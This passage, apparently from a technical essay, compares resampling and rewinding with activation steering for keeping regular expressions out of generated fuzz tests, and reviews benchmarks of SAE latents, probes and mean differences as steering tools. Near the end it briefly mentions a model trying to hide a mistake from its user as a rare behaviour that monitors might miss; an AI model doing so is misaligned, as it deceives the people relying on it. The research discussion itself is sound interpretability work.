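A reader asked why Benchify couldn't simply check the output for regular expressions and generate it again when it found one. If each attempt breaks a given rule with probability r, and there are m independent rules, the average number of attempts is

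1 / (1 − r)^m

Another reader used this arithmetic to show when resampling becomes expensive:

| Chance of breaking each rule | One rule | Twenty rules |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 attempts | 8.2 attempts |
| 1% | 1.01 attempts | 1.2 attempts |

Benchify's prompt already handled everything except regular expressions, which left one rule to enforce. If the model breaks that rule 10% of the time, resampling adds 11% to the computation needed for generation, and it requires no SAE, probe or labelled data. With twenty such rules, steering that reduced each failure rate from 10% to 1% would save most of the computation.

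The average failure rate can be misleading, though. Suppose one request in nine leads to a regular expression 90% of the time and the others never do. The overall rate is still 10%, but the average number of attempts rises to two, because the difficult requests need ten each on average. If a request always led to a regular expression, resampling would never finish. The discussion doesn't give Benchify's actual failure rate, so we can't tell how much resampling the company would have needed.

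The Tilde team replied that resampling was a strong baseline that would probably do well, and that they hadn't considered it. They agreed with Marks that the model would have to rewrite whole blocks of code instead of single lines. By the time a model writes a regular expression, the earlier code often already depends on using one, for example because it doesn't create the variables that another solution would need.

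Rewriting only the failed blocks may still require generating much less code than starting over. Suppose a program has ten blocks of equal length and the twenty rules from the table fail independently across them. The whole program passes 12% of the time, so each block passes 81% of the time. Regenerating only the failed blocks means writing the equivalent of 1.23 programs, compared with 8.2 when every failure forces a restart. Real failures won't be so evenly spread, and checking a block is harder when the problem depends on later code.

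The team also said it was looking for further tasks in which string matching can't measure success, since steering is most likely to be practical there. This plan is reasonable, but it implies that Benchify's task was not a strong test of whether anyone needs steering.

Arthur Conmy suggested rewinding only part of the test. Every 100 tokens or so, a program would check the recent text for regular expressions. If it found one, it would go back about 100 tokens, insert a comment telling the model not to use them, and let the model continue. Pai thought this was a reasonable baseline but objected that the resampling would take a lot of compute and that a useful comment would be difficult to insert. The objection about compute seems weak. If the server keeps the computations for the earlier text, one rewind in a 1,000-token test adds only about 10% to the tokens generated.

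The second objection has some support from *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026), which tested security rules that interrupt a model as it writes code. The paper calls its method steering, but the rules come from static analysis, which inspects code without running it, and not from the model's activations. For each rule, the researchers subtracted the share of cases that the interruption broke from the share that it solved. These are the results for DeepSeek-flash on RiskyPy, one of the test sets:

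| What triggers the interruption | Cases | Net change |
|---|---|---|
| Running text as code with `eval` | 33 | +63.6 points |
| Loading data with `pickle` | 12 | +41.7 points |
| Using an unsafe XML parser | 99 | +28.3 points |
| Running a command through the shell | 45 | −2.2 points |
| Opening a web address built while the program runs | 73 | −4.1 points |

With Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, the net effect was negative for every rule that had at least ten cases. Qwen2.5-72B has about five times as many parameters but did hardly better, with a positive result only for the XML rule.

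The paper points out that removing `eval` from a program that evaluates expressions means restructuring the code around it. This resembles the Tilde team's point about commitment, yet DeepSeek-flash had its largest gain on the `eval` rule. Interrupting a model can therefore work even when the repair is extensive, but developers have to test it on the model they use. Discarding the whole output avoids the risk of a failed repair, because the new attempt doesn't have to fit existing code.

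### What a fair retest would need

No independent replication of *Sieve* seems to have appeared by October 2026. The Rakuten project provides separate evidence that SAE probes can do well on a company's data, but it concerns detecting personal information and doesn't involve steering. A fair retest of the original result would need at least the following:

1. Use new requests for fuzz tests, complete with Benchify's other requirements or realistic substitutes. Keep them out of every choice of latent, layer, strength and threshold.
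2. Train the probe on the model's own code, with a parser's labels for the tokens before each statement and with near misses among the negatives. Increase the number of examples until the score levels off.
3. Let the probe use any layer. The released SAEs cover only layers 8, 10 and 12, while Kantamneni and colleagues got their best probes for Llama 3.1 8B from layer 16.
4. Test all four combinations of gate and direction, with the same number of trial settings for each, so that none benefits from more chances to get lucky.
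5. Include a current model with a good prompt, resampling of complete outputs, and the rewinding method.
6. Count regular expressions with the parser, then run the tests on correct programs and on programs with known bugs. Record whether the model followed its other instructions, and how long generation took.

Running the generated tests matters more than counting the regular expressions in them. An empty test contains none and never fails on a correct program, but it finds no bugs.

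The retest would also need about 590 tests per method to distinguish a method that leaves regular expressions in 5% of tests from one that leaves them in 2%, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Generating the tests with an 8-billion-parameter model would take only a few hours of computing, but preparing correct and faulty programs to run them on would probably take much longer.

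## How probes and sparse autoencoders compare at steering

In AXBENCH, Wu and colleagues' benchmark, linear probes are among the best methods for detecting a concept but among the worst for steering towards it. SAE latents steer somewhat better than a probe's weights but worse than the mean difference. In later studies, choosing the latents more carefully made SAE steering much better, but prompting still worked better in the two studies that compared them.

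### How AXBENCH scores a steered reply

Wu and colleagues steered the chat versions of Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, at two layers each. For each layer they took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia, a public website that gives automatically written descriptions of SAE latents. A typical concept is "references to rental services and associated equipment". The model has to answer an ordinary instruction and work the concept into its answer. GPT-4o-mini then gives the reply 0, 1 or 2 for each of three things: whether it contains the concept (C), whether it relates to the instruction (I), and whether it is fluent (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

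overall = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

and it is zero if any of the three is zero.

Jørgensen and Hansen used the same scoring. When they asked Gemma 2 9B for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, while clamping a latent for China, it recommended sights in Beijing. The reply scored C = 2, I = 0 and F = 1. The ordinary average of these scores is 1, but the harmonic mean is 0 because 1/I grows without limit as I approaches zero. With a latent for alcohol, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly. That reply scored C = 2, I = 2 and F = 1, so its harmonic mean is 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5.

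The lowest score above zero is 1, which a reply gets for three ratings of 1. An average of 0.1 means that at most 10% of replies scored above zero, so the averages below reflect how many replies scored above zero more than how high those replies scored.

Some of the language model's ratings are clearly wrong. In one of Jørgensen and Hansen's examples, steering towards "training" filled a drawing of a house with the word "hypertrophy", but the model gave it a concept score of 0, even though hypertrophy means muscle growth. They also ran a small trial with Danish students, who tended to give higher ratings than the language model on some of the scores. They found no clear evidence that the model's ratings were biased towards one steering method.

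### Good detectors that steer badly

The table gives averages over the four combinations of model and layer. LoRA is a lightweight form of finetuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. LoReFT trains a small edit to the activations. ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' method, trains a single direction jointly for detection and steering.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
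|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 |
| Full finetuning (2B model only) | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, from its published description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Trained steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |

The probe and the mean difference use the same 144 examples per concept and detect concepts equally well, but the mean difference scores more than twice as high at steering. This is probably because the probe's weights also cancel distractors. Wu and colleagues also chose the probe's training settings by its AUROC on ten concepts, so no part of its training selected for steering.

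Labels had a similar effect on the SAE. When Wu and colleagues used the training examples to pick the latent with the best AUROC, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering got slightly worse.

The vector that performed worst was trained for steering, to maximise the probability of the positive replies when added to the activations at a strength of 1. It may have failed because the test rescaled it. AXBENCH sets the strength to a chosen factor times the largest detection score, and the result may be far from 1.

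ReFT-r1 avoids this problem because its training already scales the steering vector by detection scores. It averages the k highest token scores in a text, multiplies the direction by that average, adds the product to every activation, and adjusts the direction to make the positive replies more probable. The trained direction detects about as well as a probe and scores over five times as high at steering. A developer who already has examples for a probe can get a much better steering vector from them by changing the training objective, provided that the positive examples are replies worth imitating.

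The SAE's results might improve with better descriptions of its latents. Wu and colleagues point out that Neuronpedia's descriptions often concern single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. For the 2B model, they also had to use SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on the base model instead of the chat model. They steered with the SAE by adding the decoder direction, which scored 0.165, instead of clamping the latent, which scored 0.088.

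### Directions for thousands of concepts

SAEs are usually attractive because they provide thousands of directions. Wu and colleagues obtained directions on the same scale from labelled data by generating examples for about 16,000 concepts per model and training a ReFT-r1 direction for each. At their price of $0.008 per concept, the text for a dictionary of this size costs about $130. The concepts have to be known in advance, whereas an SAE might reveal one that nobody had thought of. But adding a concept to the labelled dictionary doesn't require retraining the rest.

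They then tried to remove the examples as well. They finetuned Gemma 2 2B to read a concept's description and predict its ReFT-r1 direction, and tested it on concepts that it had not seen in training:

| Direction at layer 20 | Detection, 2B | Steering, 2B | Detection, 9B | Steering, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on examples | 0.965 | 0.509 | 0.966 | 0.630 |
| Predicted from the description | 0.945 | 0.415 | 0.965 | 0.466 |
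| SAE latent | 0.755 | 0.151 | 0.631 | 0.191 |

The predicted directions lose little accuracy at detection and about a fifth to a quarter of the steering score. If predicting directions works outside AXBENCH, a new target would need labelled data only for testing. It may work less well there, because the new concepts came from the same lists as the training concepts, and those lists contain very similar concepts, such as several descriptions of error messages in code. The detection test is also easy, since the word-count classifier did well on it.

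### Latents that respond to a concept and latents that produce it

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) attributes AXBENCH's poor SAE results partly to the choice of latents. A latent's description is usually based on the text that activates it, but amplifying the latent doesn't necessarily make the model write similar text.

They measure both properties by first multiplying a latent's decoder direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its last activation into token scores. This gives the 20 tokens that the latent promotes most. The latent then gets two scores:

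- The **input score** is the share of the tokens that activate it most strongly that also appear in this list.
- The **output score** comes from amplifying the latent while the model continues a neutral opening, "In my experience,". If the listed token that now ranks highest has rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of V tokens, the score is roughly (1 − r/V)p.

Gemma 2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so for any likely token the output score is practically its probability.

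One latent in Gemma 2 2B responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Amplifying it moderately had no visible effect on the text, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing from "primary". Another latent, which promotes "hair", has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it produced a readable sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. Few latents score highly on both measures, and those with high input scores are mostly in the first half of the model, while those with high output scores are mostly in the last third.

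The latent that best detects regular expressions may therefore be the wrong one to steer with. Calculating an output score takes about six seconds on one GPU and needs no labels, so it is an easy check to run before a longer steering experiment.

Arad and colleagues repeated AXBENCH's SAE test on the 9B model, first with every latent and then only with those whose output score was at least 0.1. The other rows come from Wu and colleagues:

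| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, original result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated with all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, repeated with high output scores only | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Mean difference | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a nearly threefold improvement. But filtering multiplied the score by only 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31 compared with their unfiltered results. The rest came from repeating the test, and they suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge could explain it. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge instead of GPT-4o-mini.

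Another likely cause is the order of averaging. AXBENCH calculates a harmonic mean for each reply and then averages those means. Arad and colleagues average C, I and F over a concept's five test replies and then take the harmonic mean of the averages. Suppose one reply contains the concept but ignores the instruction (C = 2, I = 0, F = 2), and another does the opposite (C = 0, I = 2, F = 2). Both score 0 in AXBENCH. Averaging first gives C = 1, I = 1 and F = 2, whose harmonic mean is 1.2, even though neither reply both contains the concept and follows the instruction. Averaging first can never give a lower score than AXBENCH's method and will often give a higher one, so the SAE rows from the repeated test aren't directly comparable with the others.

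The filter also removes concepts along with their latents, so the filtered SAE score is an average over the remaining concepts, while LoRA's covers all 500. A high average doesn't help a developer who needs one particular concept if the filter has removed the only latent for it.

An earlier method tried to correct a latent's unwanted effects instead of discarding the latent. In *Improving steering vectors by targeting sparse autoencoder features* (2024), Chalnev, Siu and Conmy measured which SAE latents became more active in the text that a model wrote under steering. They used these measurements to build vectors that raise one chosen latent and disturb the others as little as possible. The method uses the SAE mainly to measure effects, and the resulting vector need not be any latent's decoder direction. In their tests, the model continued text from a fixed opening, a narrower task than responding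 to AXBENCH's instructions.

### Interpretability as a guide to steering

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs to test whether those with more interpretable latents steer better. The SAEs covered three models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity. The researchers measured interpretability by having a language model describe each latent and then use the description to predict which new texts would activate it. To measure steering, they ran AXBENCH's test on 100 latents from each SAE.

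They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau. Ignoring ties, it is

tau = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked opposite ways) / all pairs

so 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Tau was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. In other words, the more interpretable of two SAEs was also the better one for steering in about 65% of the 4,005 pairs, when a coin toss would give 50%.

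The relation was stronger among the sparsest SAEs. Tau was 0.54 with about 50 active latents per token and −0.22 with about 520, though the interval for the second value includes zero. These comparisons concern each SAE's average quality, so they don't establish how well one latent's clarity predicts its own effect.

Wang and colleagues also propose choosing latents by how much amplifying them changes the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This improved the average steering score by 53% over choosing by output score. Among the latents chosen this way, interpretability and steering were no longer correlated (tau of about 0). Both the new measure and the output score work without labels, but they find latents that strongly affect the text, which is less useful to someone who wants a particular effect.

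### Choosing latents with tagged posts

Jørgensen and Hansen start from the concept instead. They use posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, whose users have tagged them with topics such as "baseball", and look for the latents that best match each tag:

1. For every post and latent, they calculate the share of tokens on which the latent is active. The latent counts as detecting the tag if this share exceeds a threshold, and they choose the threshold that gives the best match.
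2. They score the match with a version of F1, a measure that combines missed posts and false alarms. Their version makes false alarms count as they would if only one post in 1,000 had the tag. For a tag that 1% of posts really have, each false alarm counts about ten times.
3. They drop tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with very low output scores.
4. They keep the 50 best pairs of latent and tag.

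They then clamped these latents in Gemma 2 9B, at layers 17 and 32, and scored the replies with AXBENCH's method. On several forums the average was close to LoRA's AXBENCH score of about 0.6, but prompting did better. Layer 17 and four of the forums were not used to develop the method, so the improvement isn't just a result of tuning the method to the test. But the same procedure did not steer Llama 3.1 8B well.

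In AXBENCH, Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength separately for every concept and method, and used a single fixed strength only when choosing training settings beforehand. Jørgensen and Hansen, who chose the strength separately for each latent, mistakenly describe this as one difference from AXBENCH, writing that it used one value for all.

The two studies used different amounts of data to choose the steering strength. Wu and colleagues had five replies at each of 14 strengths. Jørgensen and Hansen had 20 replies at each of 20 strengths, and repeatedly chose a strength using 15 of the replies and tested it on the other five. If the best strength works for 20% of replies, all five replies would score zero 33% of the time, making that strength look useless. With 15 replies, this would happen only 4% of the time. AXBENCH may therefore have understated every method that needs a strength,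 including the mean difference and the probe, but not LoRA or prompting, which don't need one.

Another weakness of the comparison with LoRA is that Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AXBENCH, where the concepts were longer and vaguer, instead of training it on the tags. When they repeated the prompting test on the tags, prompting also scored higher than it had in AXBENCH, possibly because the simpler labels made clearer prompts, so LoRA might have scored higher on the tags too.

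Keeping the 50 best pairs also favours the SAE, as the output-score filter did. The results show that latents that match a tag very closely can steer well. They don't measure how often a target chosen in advance has such a latent, which determines whether an SAE is worth training.

This method uses labels, which is the most serious problem for the claim that SAEs save labelling. On Stack Exchange the labels took no extra work, because users had already tagged their posts, and Stack Overflow has a tag for regular expressions. But a post about regular expressions is different from the point where a model is about to write one, and most targets for a safety monitor have no tags. A developer would have to write the examples, and 50 positives and 50 negatives would already be enough for some probes, such as Checkervarty's for high-stakes situations.

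Those examples could also be used to compute a mean difference for each tag, but Jørgensen and Hansen did not compare their latents with mean differences. That comparison would separate the SAE's contribution from that of the labels. If the mean differences steered as well as the latents, the SAE would have required extra training compute without improving the steering.

Some evidence suggests that the SAE contributes to steering. When Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the tags with Neuronpedia's descriptions, the latents their method had chosen still steered better than random ones. This remained true when they left out the output score. A latent that closely matches a human topic therefore seems more likely to steer well. This is slightly at odds with AXBENCH, where choosing latents by detection did not help. But AXBENCH had to choose a latent for every concept, including those that no latent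 matched well.

### Whether a latent causes what its label describes

A latent can score well on a steering benchmark and still have a misleading label, because steering successfully at one strength doesn't show what happens at others. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) propose testing a grid of strengths and directions. The strengths range from strongly negative to strongly positive, and the directions can come from a single latent, several latents together, or a random choice.

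One latent in Qwen3-1.7B had the label "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active when the model denied having thoughts or emotions. If the latent caused these disclaimers, increasing its strength should have produced more of them, or at least no fewer. The results below are for questions about the model's identity, with 96 replies at each strength. Activations at the latent's layer have an average length of about 1,577.

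| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |

Steering this latent in either direction made disclaimers rarer, so a developer who trusted its label and amplified it to get more disclaimers would have got fewer. At +500, the model began to write in a contemplative voice and claimed to be deep in introspection.

However, much of the contemplative text was repetitive, so this part of the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. At +500, the usual automatic check, which looks for words repeated in a row and very short replies, found no problem. But the share of distinct words had fallen to less than half its usual value, and only 12 of the 96 replies were free of heavy repetition. Counting distinct words is also worth copying, since it takes almost no compute and catches repetition that the usual check misses.

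Gemma 2 2B provides a cleaner case. Steering against a similar latent at a strength of −200 reduced the share of replies with disclaimers from 97% to 61%, and 89% of the steered replies passed the check for repetition. The model also spoke as "we" in every steered reply, compared with 6% of replies without steering.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen then applied a fixed rule to the 50 latents in Qwen that best distinguished the model's introspective answers, and found no other convincing switch in style. By the time steering was strong enough to change the style, the text was usually already incoherent. The two cases show that a label can fail in this way, but they give little indication of how often.

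Their grid also includes suppression, for which they chose three latents in Qwen that all seemed to concern the philosophy of mind. Suppressing any one of them at a strength of −500 left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. Suppressing all three together produced recipes with meaningless codes in place of some ingredients and quantities. This happened in 7 of 72 replies, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions that changed the activations by a similar amount. Suppressing five other sets of three latents never produced these codes in 360 replies, although it often damaged the text in other ways.

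No one would have predicted trouble with soup recipes from any of the three labels. If suppressing one latent for regular expressions isn't enough and a developer suppresses several, the developer has to test the combination on unrelated tasks, because testing each latent separately could miss the damage.

### What the benchmarks leave out

No model in these studies has more than 9 billion parameters, and most of the results come from the Gemma 2 family. Within AXBENCH, prompting gained a lot from the larger model, and steering with activations gained almost nothing:

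| Method | Average steering score, 2B | Average steering score, 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| Mean difference | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| SAE latent | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Linear probe | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the results fit Marks's guess that larger models would have obeyed Benchify's prompt without any intervention. Researchers have steered larger models, including Llama-3.3-70B and the 35-billion-parameter Qwen agent, but those experiments did not compare an SAE latent with a mean difference.

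The benchmarks also provide little evidence about rare behaviours. AXBENCH took its concepts from descriptions of existing latents, so every concept began with a latent that supposedly represented it. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only tags with at least 50 posts. A model's attempt to hide a mistake from its user may be too rare in an SAE's training data to have its own latent, and none of these tests would show that the latent was missing. Wu and colleagues did test detection with only about 1% positives, but they used the same ordinary concepts. The ranking of methods hardly changed, and SAEs still did poorly.

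AXBENCH also tests only adding a concept, while Benchify needed to remove one. Every instruction in the steering test calls for the concept, and the intervention acts on every token. A gate could therefore only make the results worse, so AXBENCH can't measure the benefit of the gate built into clamping a latent to zero, which may be the main practical advantage of SAEs. Fereidouni and colleagues measured the suppression of toxic text and its side effects, but they compared different gates, not SAE latents against mean differences.

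AXBENCH's scoring could be adapted to measure suppression, but the test would need different instructions. Replacing the concept score C with 2 − C would give full marks to a reply without the concept. But an unsteered model seldom mentions rental equipment when someone asks about natural selection, so it would score almost perfectly. The test would need one set of instructions that usually draw out the target concept, scored with 2 − C, and another set that usually don't. On the second set, any loss of quality compared with the unsteered reply would count against the method.
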